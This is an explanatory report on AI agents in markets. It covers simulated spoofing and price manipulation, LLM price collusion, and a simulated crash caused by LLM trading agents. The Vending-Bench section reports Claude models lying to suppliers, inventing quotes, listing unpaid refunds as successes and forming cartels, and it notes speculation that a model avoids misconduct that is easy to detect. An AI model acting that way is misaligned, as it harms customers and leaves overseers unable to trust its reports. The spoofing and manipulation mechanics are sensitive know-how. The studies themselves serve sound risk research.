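| Learner with every action | $61,764 | 0.755 |
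| The same, with a smaller reward when the score is high | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| The same, steered away from actions that raise the score | $21,871 | 0.043 |

When every action was available, the learner spoofed and earned about 150 times as much as the learner that could not spoof. Most of its profit came from the ten fast traders. It also had rare but very large losses, probably when another trader filled its false orders.

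Byrd made spoofing fairly easy for the learner to discover. The learner had the order types that spoofing needs, and ten of its opponents relied on the signal that spoofing distorts. Real markets also have those order types and traders who rely on that signal. But a real firm that kept losing money to a false signal would stop trusting it, so spoofing would probably earn much less in a real market.

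The last two rows deserve some suspicion. Byrd presents the traders in them as profitable without spoofing, yet they earned around 50 times as much as the restricted learner, and the fast traders' losses were also about 50 times as large. The traders in these rows may have found an honest strategy that the restricted learner couldn't carry out with the orders it was allowed, or a form of spoofing that the detector misses. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only behaviour the detector recognises. In earlier work that Byrd describes, Wang and Wellman trained a spoofer to evade a detector by making its orders look like market making.

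*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests whether a program can learn to manipulate prices from limited, noisy data. In the simulated market, a trade ten times as large has only 1.26 times the lasting effect on the price. A trader can exploit this by buying in many small trades and selling in a few large ones.

In a simplified version, every trade, whatever its size, moves the price of a $20 share by one cent. Ten purchases of 100 shares each raise the price to $20.10, at an average cost of about $20.05 per share. Selling all 1,000 shares in one trade at about $20.09 then earns roughly $40, minus the extra cost of selling so many at once.

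At moderate volatility, the learner made money this way without knowing how trades affected prices. It did better than a method that started with the correct formula but had to estimate its constants from the same amount of data. At high volatility, both failed because random price moves hid the effect of the trades.

The trader in this experiment had to begin and end with no shares, and prices had no trend to exploit, so manipulation was the only way to make a profit. The result shows that a program can learn to manipulate a price, but Byrd's experiment is better evidence that a program will do so when honest trading is also profitable.

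Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan has reproduced spoofing in simulations, but evidence from real markets is thin. Wellman says in the Future of Life Institute's *The Financial World of AI* that researchers do not know how much real manipulation is automated, partly because trading firms are secretive.

### How pricing programs keep prices high

Sellers can also harm customers without deceiving anyone, by all keeping their prices high. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $150 that day. The other shop then cuts its price too, and both earn $60 a day from then on. The first shop gains $50 once but loses $40 every day after that, so an owner who cares about future profit keeps the price high.

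Economists measure patience with a discount factor *δ*, the value today of a dollar that arrives in the next period. If the punishment lasts forever, keeping the high price pays when

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

where *D* is the profit from undercutting, *C* the profit when both prices stay high and *N* the profit after the price war begins. Here the threshold is 50/90, or about 0.56. The shops need not exchange a single message. Each only has to see the other's price and expect retaliation.

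Calvano and co-authors (2020) showed that programs can learn to collude. Their sellers used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. According to Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, these programs learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) extended this work to financial markets, where speculators using Q-learning programs kept their profits above the competitive level.

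These programs learn slowly. Calvano and co-authors considered a program to have finished learning once its preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. At one price a day, that stretch alone would take 274 years.

The result also depends on the learning method. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After 10 million periods, prices were near cost, the competitive outcome, in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include a program called UCB. UCB favours prices whose profit is still uncertain, and when two copies of it competed, their prices stayed near the highest allowed.

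### LLMs as sellers

An LLM needs no such training period. Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and co-authors had used. In each of 300 rounds, each model saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profit, and notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The researchers told it to maximise the user's long-run profit, but not how customers would react to prices or that its rival was a program. It could not send messages. Prices consistently settled above the competitive level, at which neither seller could increase its profit in a single round by changing only its own price.

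The models' notes sometimes mentioned wanting to avoid price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced a model's notes with one of these sentences. The model's next price rose by about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. Because the notes influenced prices, they are more useful as evidence than an explanation written afterward.

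The evidence that models actually punish rivals is weaker. When a rival changed its price by a dollar, a model followed by moving its own price about 10 cents in the next round under one instruction, and about two cents under another. A model's prediction of a price war may affect prices more than any price war it starts.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a newer model, and prices were still above the competitive level. The average was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

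Identical sellers are a special case, though. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, running each combination ten times with an openly available DeepSeek model. They instructed "patient" sellers to care about future profits.

| Sellers | Price compared with the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | +22% |
| Three patient LLMs | +36% |
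| Four patient LLMs | +11% |
| Five patient LLMs | +3% |
| One patient LLM and one that cares only about immediate profit | +10% |
| Two LLMs, one with less data on its rival's past prices | +7% |
| One LLM and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | +2% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the same LLM | +21% |

Better models may make collusion less fragile than it looks here. With GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers kept prices 57% above the competitive level, and still 42% above it when they had unequal data. With the DeepSeek model, unequal data removed two-thirds of the increase. Having more sellers doesn't always prevent collusion either. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms that chose how much to produce kept prices above the competitive level in all three experiments.

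Ordinary engineering choices can also affect whether LLM sellers keep prices high. In the study by Bichler and colleagues, LLMs kept prices high when they saw the full record of rival prices and set one price each period. When two competing LLMs instead each saw a summary of their own past results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods, prices fell toward cost. A firm might choose the second design just to save money on LLM calls, and an inspector who read only the prompt would miss the difference.

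### How much the wording of the goal mattered

Fish and colleagues compared two instructions that both put long-run profit first. One told the model not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged it to try aggressive options and told it that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Under the second instruction, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Under the first, prices were substantially higher and total profits were close to a monopolist's. When asked, models given the first instruction also said that a lower price sells more, so the wording changed their emphasis without giving them new information.

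The effect of a sentence in a prompt is hard to predict. The researchers told another group of models that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which in theory should make undercutting more attractive. The average price hardly changed, but the models' notes discussed price wars 1.7 times as often. Perhaps any mention of the future made the models reason about it more.

When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to cost. The same model also sold near cost when its goal was only immediate profit, with no mention of collusion. It seems to either keep prices high or give up nearly all of its profit. These figures come from only five runs each, and a firm has a reason to leave out an instruction that reduces its profit so much.

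The objection that the prompt invites the misconduct is stronger against tests that put a model under explicit pressure to make money. It is not convincing for the pricing tests, because neither instruction that Fish and colleagues compared suggests cooperating with a rival or punishing one. Asking a model about its intentions doesn't help much. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user into collusion, it said no.

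### Lies and cartels in simulated businesses

In an early test, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio for a company under financial pressure. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. Nobody had instructed it to do either. The researchers built the scenario around one tempting tip, so the test shows that a model can behave this way but provides little evidence of how often one would.

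Later tests last longer and leave more decisions to the model. In Vending-Bench 2, built by Andon Labs, an LLM agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and deals with disruptions, and its score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines in the same place and lets the agents email each other. The agents are told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance after a year.

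Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought only from that firm, while also ordering from the firm's competitors. The supplier cut its prices by 40%, according to Claude World, an unofficial website about the models. The agent also invented quotes from competing suppliers and listed refunds it had not paid among the year's successes. In Arena, it recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that the agent sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it.

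Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 continued only one of these practices, price-fixing, and did it less often. Across five Arena runs, the later Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude.

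Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, however, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm. One refusal is weak evidence, but the idea is worth testing properly because, if it is true, monitoring would be much less reliable.

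Opus 5 followed in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented supplier quotes, paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs and broke 11 truces with rivals, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors anyway. Breaking a truce is dishonest toward the rival but can lower prices, so the broken truces may not have hurt customers.

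The instruction to do whatever it takes makes these results harder to interpret, because a person might reasonably read it as permission to use rough tactics in a game. But every model received the same instruction, and they behaved very differently. In an earlier Arena test, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers, refunded customers and still earned more than Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol won the contest in which Opus 5 broke its truces. Individual lies could be profitable, as the 40% discount shows, but an agent could do well without them.

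The models also often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers "are part of the simulation anyway". If that is why it cheated, it might treat real customers better. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Petersson of Andon Labs answers that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that these models can reliably tell a test from a real business. That is a good reason to take the results seriously, though it doesn't show that the same model would cheat a real customer. Suspecting a test could also make a model behave better than it would in a real business, because it expects someone to check.

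TechFeed also reports that Anthropic announced, five days before Andon Labs published its results, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The two findings may be compatible, because Anthropic used standard audit scenarios, while Andon Labs had the model compete for money over a year. A firm that plans to let an agent negotiate should probably give more weight to tests like Andon Labs's.

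### What real businesses have shown so far

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office in an experiment called Project Vend. The model's expensive mistakes mostly came from being too generous or careless. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. The false payment details were an error rather than a lie told for profit, because they could only lose the shop money.

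By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or related firms. LLM agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Sales from the machines totaled just over $14,000, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Because so little money was at stake and the customers knew a lot about AI, we can learn little from them about how an agent would behave if it had a large budget and negotiated with strangers.

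Evidence on real pricing programs comes mostly from older software. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and co-authors' (2024) study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing software raised profit margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. Collusion explains this better than good demand prediction does, since good predictions should help a station whatever its neighbours use. But the stations chose when to adopt the software, and higher margins don't prove that it was punishing price cuts.

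There is less evidence about LLMs. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues say such systems are too new to have produced a useful amount of public data. It is too early to say whether LLM agents collude in real markets.

### Why spending and position limits miss this conduct

A position limit would have done little in the trading experiments. Byrd's learner always bought the same number of shares, and the trader that Tsaknaki and colleagues studied ended with no shares. A limit that counts outstanding orders would restrict a spoofer more, because the false orders are large. But the smallest false orders Byrd tested were 750 shares, and with them the learner still made $23,644 a day, about 58 times as much as the learner that could not spoof. A limit with enough room for ordinary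 trading might well allow orders of that size.

Spending limits work even less well in the simulated shops. A seller that keeps its price high spends nothing extra. Opus 4.6 paid its supplier less because it falsely claimed to be loyal, and an agent that refuses refunds also saves money. A spending limit would therefore stop an honest agent sooner than one that cheats. Loss limits have the same weakness, because they stop agents whose strategies fail, and these strategies worked.

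The changes that did help in the experiments restricted what an agent could do or see. Byrd's learner did not spoof when it could neither place waiting orders nor cancel them, and the LLM sellers charged less when one of them had less data about its rival's prices. Such restrictions can be expensive, because a market maker that cannot cancel its orders will lose money whenever news moves the price. For a shop agent, a cheaper check would be for software to hold any message that quotes a competitor's price until it finds that quote in the agent's incoming mail.

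## A simulated crash with LLM trading agents

An LLM agent that follows every rule and deceives nobody can still harm a market if hundreds of other agents make the same trade within a few minutes. Wang and Saxena built a simulation to find out how many agents it would take to cause this harm and what would stop them. They first checked which controls published trading agents have and measured how three LLMs react to news.

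### Controls missing from published agents

Wang and Saxena selected 15 academic designs from 127 candidate papers and rated each against a checklist. The criteria included whether an agent could see a crash coming, react quickly, contain its losses and recover. No design earned full credit on any of those four points. None of the selected papers describes a halt that works without waiting for the LLM, and no design both records where a news item came from and looks for a second source before acting on it.

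Seven of the 15 designs have an official code release, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the LLM. In TradingAgents, the only stop-loss is a number that the model writes into its report. FinAgent's code includes a stop-loss strategy that the program never uses. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent that monitors risk, but its code contains neither. TradingGroup's paper describes a stop-loss that users can configure, but its code has not been released.

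All seven are research prototypes, and none can send an order to a broker. The gap matters once somebody connects one to a real account. A US broker would still have to check the agent's orders at its gateway, but an order to sell 300 shares that the customer owns would pass any sensible check.

An LLM, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did most of the code audit. It had seen the researchers' ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its own. But it is fairly simple to check whether a program contains a working stop-loss, so this finding is more reliable than the finer ratings.

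### How three models reacted to real hoaxes

Wang and Saxena tested three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 108 market situations, three times each. In every situation the model held 300 shares, which it had either just bought or held at a 3% loss. The price had moved between −6% and +6% in five minutes. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

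After the report, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna usually did. Nearly all of these orders were for the whole position. DeepSeek and Luna also usually sold after a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation, so the reaction did not depend much on the wording.

Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

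The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex within 16 minutes. In 2013, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account briefly erased $136 billion from the US stock market.

| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
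| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |

Luna usually answered that the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report needed confirmation. It was less careful with the press release, perhaps because the release looked like an official source.

The figures for the Associated Press tweet come from a version that replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". With the original wording, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini apparently relied on recall of the event rather than an assessment of the claim. Such recall won't help with a new hoax, so a test that uses famous hoaxes word for word could make a model look safer than it is.

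Selling on a report of an investigation can make sense for a single investor. If the report is true, the price will probably fall, and the first to sell will lose least. It becomes a problem when many agents sell at once.

### The simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in one stock that is always worth $100. Each second, the price moves according to this rule:

price change = −*λ* × (shares sold − shares bought) + random noise

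The price impact, *λ*, starts at $0.0004 per share, so an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. *λ* can rise fivefold when prices become volatile, which imitates the loss of buyers in 2010.

Value traders know the stock is worth $100, and they buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. A steady sale therefore pushes the price down until they are buying as fast as others are selling. If somebody sells 200 shares a second, the price settles at about $97.50, where value traders buy 200 shares a second.

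Each agent manages 300 shares for one small investor and decides every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needs in its fastest configuration. The agents don't all decide at the same moment. Their chances of buying or selling come from the models' answers in the earlier test. Wang and Saxena ran most settings 50 times and counted a fall to $95 or lower as a crash.

### How one headline causes a crash

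The simulation is set up so that the fake headline alone lowers the price by only 0.1%. The headline reaches 14 out of 15 agents because 14 of the 15 published designs read news.

| Agents following DeepSeek's answers | Runs that crash after the headline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

Luna and Gemini gave similar results. With 400 agents, the price fell about 9.6% on average at its lowest point, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings compared with doing nothing. A manipulator who sold the stock short before posting the headline could profit without hacking any agents.

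The manipulator could even be another program. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulated trader that controlled an LLM's posts on a social feed. This trader learned to mislead a second trader that followed public sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

The crash happens because the agents sell whole positions within one 240-second cycle. To show why speed matters, the table compares them with two large sell programs in the same market. The fourth column divides the selling rate by 80, as in the earlier example.

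| Seller | Shares sold | Time | Expected fall | Average fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Larger sell program, modelled on 2010 | 220,000 | 5 minutes | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | About 112,000 | 4 minutes | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The agents sell slightly fewer shares than the first program, but in less than half the time. The simple calculation underestimates their effect, probably because their orders arrive in batches of 300 shares and each batch moves the price more as the market becomes volatile.

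Spreading out sales helps, but not when there are too many agents. When each agent split its sale into four orders over one cycle, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did. In another test, the agents made decisions at different intervals, from one minute to ten. The market crashed in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% of runs with 600. This test is probably more realistic than the main one, because real agents don't share a clock.

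### Agents that sell because the price is falling

Some agents could also deepen a fall they hadn't started. DeepSeek agents tended to sell when their positions were losing money, so they sold when someone else's sale pushed the price down. With 400 of them in the market, the price fall triggered by the smaller sell program grew from 2.6% to 6.7% on average. With the larger program, the fall grew from 9.2% to 17.3%, and the agents' owners finished 6.9% behind investors who simply held the stock.

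Luna's agents had no such effect because they didn't react to price changes unless there was news. With 400 Gemini agents, which bought part of the dip, the larger fall was 10.8%. The choice of model therefore made a large difference here but very little after the fake headline.

Each probability comes from only nine answers, so Wang and Saxena redrew the answers at random to see how much the results changed. The 17.3% figure mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. Results for the smaller program varied much more, and with 300 DeepSeek agents it caused a crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the draw.

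Prices fell further when the agents made decisions faster. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the larger fall reached 35.9%. Slower agents give other traders time to buy.

### What each control did

Wang and Saxena tested three controls, each of which works outside the LLM.

- **Fast freeze:** software blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. It acts as an automatic kill switch that later resets itself, and it needs no LLM call.
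- **Hard limits:** an agent can't hold more than 300 shares, and it must stop trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. The software uses the broker's prices rather than anything the LLM has read.
- **Second source:** an agent can't act on a headline until another source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last row shows the result for Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the trading pause that US exchanges already use.

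| Control | Fake headline | Sell program | Larger sell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| LULD only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

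Checking a second source stops the fake headline but does not affect agents that react to prices. The check also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs still crashed. Checking only the source's name would be weaker still, because the real hoaxes came through a press-release service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts.

Hard limits work better against the sell programs than against the headline. After the headline, agents start selling before they have lost anything, so they don't trigger the loss limit, and 6% of runs still crashed.

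The freeze was the best single control, but it triggers very easily. It takes effect when the price falls by more than three times its normal one-minute variation, which is roughly 15 to 25 cents in the model. Two agents that sell at nearly the same moment can set it off. In an hour with no shock, it froze 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Real prices jump more than the model's random noise, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice. A looser threshold of five times the normal variation, combined with the hard limits, still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

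The freeze also works better in the simulation because it blocks the agents but never the value traders, who keep buying. In May 2010, trading firms that switched off their own systems withdrew their offers to buy. If LLM agents became a large share of the buyers in a stock, freezing them could remove many of the offers to buy too.

To test whether these controls would trap investors when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena ran a version in which the stock really lost 8% of its value. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below its new value, and the agents' owners did worse than if they had kept the stock. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

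### Why Limit Up-Limit Down did not start

LULD never paused trading in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the five-minute average at the centre of the band falls along with the price.

Suppose the price is steady at $100 for one minute and then falls evenly to $92 over the next four. The average over those five minutes is $96.80, so the bottom of a 5% band around it is $91.96. After an 8% fall, the price is still four cents inside the band. The band may have blocked a few trades in the simulation, since the average fall was 8.2% with LULD and 9.6% without it. But the price did not stay at the edge of the band for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause.

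The larger sell program was abrupt enough to trigger about two pauses per run. The pauses reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%, which was still well above the 9.2% fall without agents.

The test may even overstate how easily LULD would trigger. Wang and Saxena used the 5% band for large companies, but their simulated market is about as deep as a thinly traded stock's. Most smaller companies have a 10% band, which a gradual fall would be even less likely to reach.

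### Stop trading, or sell?

The hard limit leaves an agent holding its shares after a 3% loss. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss order, which sells the shares at the same threshold. With that order, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The 50 exceptions were probably Luna's runs with the smaller sell program, in which the price fell only 2.6%, too little to trigger the order.

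A hard limit keeps the first agents that reach it from selling, while a stop-loss sells their shares, which triggers the next agents' orders. Stop-losses also don't wait for the LLM, so the 240-second cycle no longer spreads the sales out. If all 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares in the same second, the price would fall by $48 even with the calm-market price impact.

The fast freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the larger sell program, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the freeze on.

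The collapse is unrealistically large, partly because a large order in the model lowers the price in proportion to its size, without limit. A real exchange would reject trades outside its price band, and real investors would have bought at different prices and chosen different triggers. But stop-loss orders did set one another off in 2010, and *Agentic Trading* lists simultaneous stop-losses among similar agents as a plausible risk.

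*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) reports a related result from a model of automated wealth management. Making clients' automatic rules less alike reduced market-wide selling, but spreading clients across several LLM providers did not. A broker that gives every agent the same default stop-loss could therefore create a risk of such selling even if its customers use different models.

When a group of agents trades the same stock, a loss limit should therefore halt each agent's trading rather than sell its shares. The advice is less clear for a single investor, because if few others have a stop-loss, selling early can prevent a much larger loss when a company is really failing. An investor who has borrowed money may not have the choice, since the lender can force a sale. A sensible compromise is to stop the agent automatically and let the owner or a slow execution program handle the shares.

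### How far to trust the numbers

The simulation gives better evidence about the mechanism than about the number of agents a real crash would need, because each simulated investor has $30,000 in the same stock, which is a lot for most small investors, and they all get the headline at about the same time. In the simulation, it took about five times as many agents to crash a market five times as deep, and 1,500 agents crashed it every time. That is about 1% of the agent accounts at one US broker, Robinhood.

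The agents are also very simple, as they can only buy, sell or hold and can't search for more information. Luna often wrote that a report needed confirmation, and a real agent with a web browser could have looked for it. All three models are cheaper versions from their families, and a stronger model might be more sceptical.

In the main runs, every agent followed the same model's answers. Mixing the three models barely helped after the headline, and 400 mixed agents still crashed the market every time. Giving the agents five different investing styles helped more when there were only 200. The share of runs that crashed fell to 4%, because some styles favoured holding. With 400 agents, every run still crashed. One style told agents to follow price trends, so Luna's agents, which had previously ignored falling prices, made the larger crash worse.

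The most important simplification is the value traders, who always know what the stock is worth, never run out of money and buy more as the price falls. The quick recovery is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding. In 2010 many buyers left because they didn't trust the prices they saw. When the simulation had half as many value traders, the larger sell program alone caused an 18.4% fall, and adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 31.6%. A market whose buyers left completely would do worse, and freezing the agents would not bring those buyers back.

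Wang and Saxena also checked whether reusing Luna's earlier answers affected the result. They had the model make each decision afresh as the simulated price moved, which took about 10,000 calls. With 200 agents, nine of ten runs crashed, the same as before. This shows that the earlier answers were a good substitute for the live model, but not that the simulated market is realistic.

### Evidence that LLMs herd less than people

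Several studies seem to point the other way. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders took turns buying or selling an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each could see earlier trades and had a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Herding meant ignoring the clue and following the crowd.

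The LLMs followed their own clues in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Telling them only to maximise profit changed little. They herded often only when the prompt also told them when herding was the best choice. With that prompt, they herded in 47% of decisions in one version, and their expected earnings rose.

This does not contradict the crash simulation, because the agents there all react to the same headline rather than copying one another. If 400 traders each have an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, about 120 will be wrong and the other 280 will outweigh them. If all 400 have the same clue, there is a 30% chance that they are all wrong. An agent that trusts its own information is a safeguard only if other agents have different information.

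Hansen and Lee also found a mistake that agents running the same model would share. When they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. An investor with one such agent might notice only an odd error, but if agents with this flaw filled the market, their trades would push prices the wrong way.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had LLMs trade in an experiment that regularly produces bubbles among people. The asset paid an average of 0.7 per period, and cash earned 5% interest, so the asset was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. In markets made up entirely of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, prices stayed close to 14. Three of the other four models produced patterns more like those of people, though with much smaller bubbles. The LLMs' strategies also varied less than people's. That is harmless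 when they can all calculate the right price, but the value of a real company is harder to calculate.

An experiment published by the European Central Bank found that copies of the same LLM don't always act alike. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had copies of DeepSeek R1 decide whether to take their money out of an investment fund. Withdrawals forced the fund to sell assets at a loss, so staying was riskier if others left. In one case, leaving paid 1, while staying paid 1.10 if nobody else left and about 0.72 if all 29 other active investors did.

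When every copy got the same prompt, some expected the others to stay and some feared they would leave, so only part of the group left. When each copy instead got its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength, they all reasoned the same way and left if their estimate was below a certain level. LLMs may therefore disagree when they have to guess what others will do. A headline about an accounting investigation requires no such guess, which may be why the models agreed so strongly on it.

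In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM traders affect prices in a simulated market. When the LLM traders had accurate information about a stock's value, adding more of them kept the price closer to it. The researchers then gave every trader the same eight comments each round, claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only LLMs trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The test was severe because the comments also told the traders to use the lower value.

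The researchers explain why a larger crowd doesn't cure shared errors. Let *σ*² be the variance of one trader's error, *ρ* the average correlation between two traders' errors and *N* the number of traders. The variance of the average error is then

(1 − *ρ*) *σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

The first part of the variance shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. Across seven LLMs, Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, so adding any number of such traders would remove only about half of the variance.

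More capable models made more similar errors, even when different companies had made the models, so there is reason to doubt that better models or a mix of providers will solve the problem. But the result comes from 21 comparisons among seven models. Because the comparisons share models, they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

The Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building their own test, *Project Logos*, which will compare LLM portfolio managers with rule-based ones in a simulated market. They want to learn what makes the managers' decisions more or less alike. In June 2026 the project was still under way, and its web page gave no results. Evidence from real trading is also missing. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applies the standard measures of herding to agents in live markets.

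## LLM agents with real accounts: safeguards, losses and terms of use

Ordinary investors can already give LLM agents real money to trade. Robinhood, a US broker with about 29 million customers, opened its accounts to agents on 27 May 2026. It applies some of the controls used on older trading programs, and under its terms customers bear most of the losses.

### What a Robinhood customer can hand to an agent

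Robinhood (2026) launched two products that day. Agentic Trading connects an agent the customer already uses, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to a separate brokerage account. The agent can trade only with the money the customer deposits there. The customer gets a notification of each trade, can watch the agent's activity live and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

The Agentic Credit Card gives an agent a virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer controls. The customer can require approval for every purchase and can delete the card at any time.

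Both products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an LLM agent use outside services. An early list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* has ten tools. Seven look up information, and the other three simulate, place or cancel an order. None withdraws money. A short list like this is a safeguard, but it does not restrict other tools the agent may have, such as a web browser.

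Robinhood at first let agents trade only shares. It had added options by July and crypto later, according to Finder, a product comparison site. Agents still cannot trade futures, combine several options in one order or transfer crypto to anyone.

On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside its own app, so customers no longer need an outside agent. Customers can choose which model to use, and the options include OpenAI's. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they also include Anthropic's. Robinhood also plans to add Loops, standing instructions that an agent carries out on a schedule or around the clock.

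Robinhood has competition. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, and the payment firms Stripe and Ramp offer virtual cards for them.

### How many accounts there are

Published figures differ mainly because the number has grown quickly. All of these came from Robinhood, some of them through other outlets.

| Date in 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Early July | More than 70,000 agent accounts |
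| 29 September | Over 150,000 customers with agent accounts |
| Later in the autumn | About 200,000 customers, who had traded more than $1.6 billion |
| 27 October | Over $250 million held in agent accounts |

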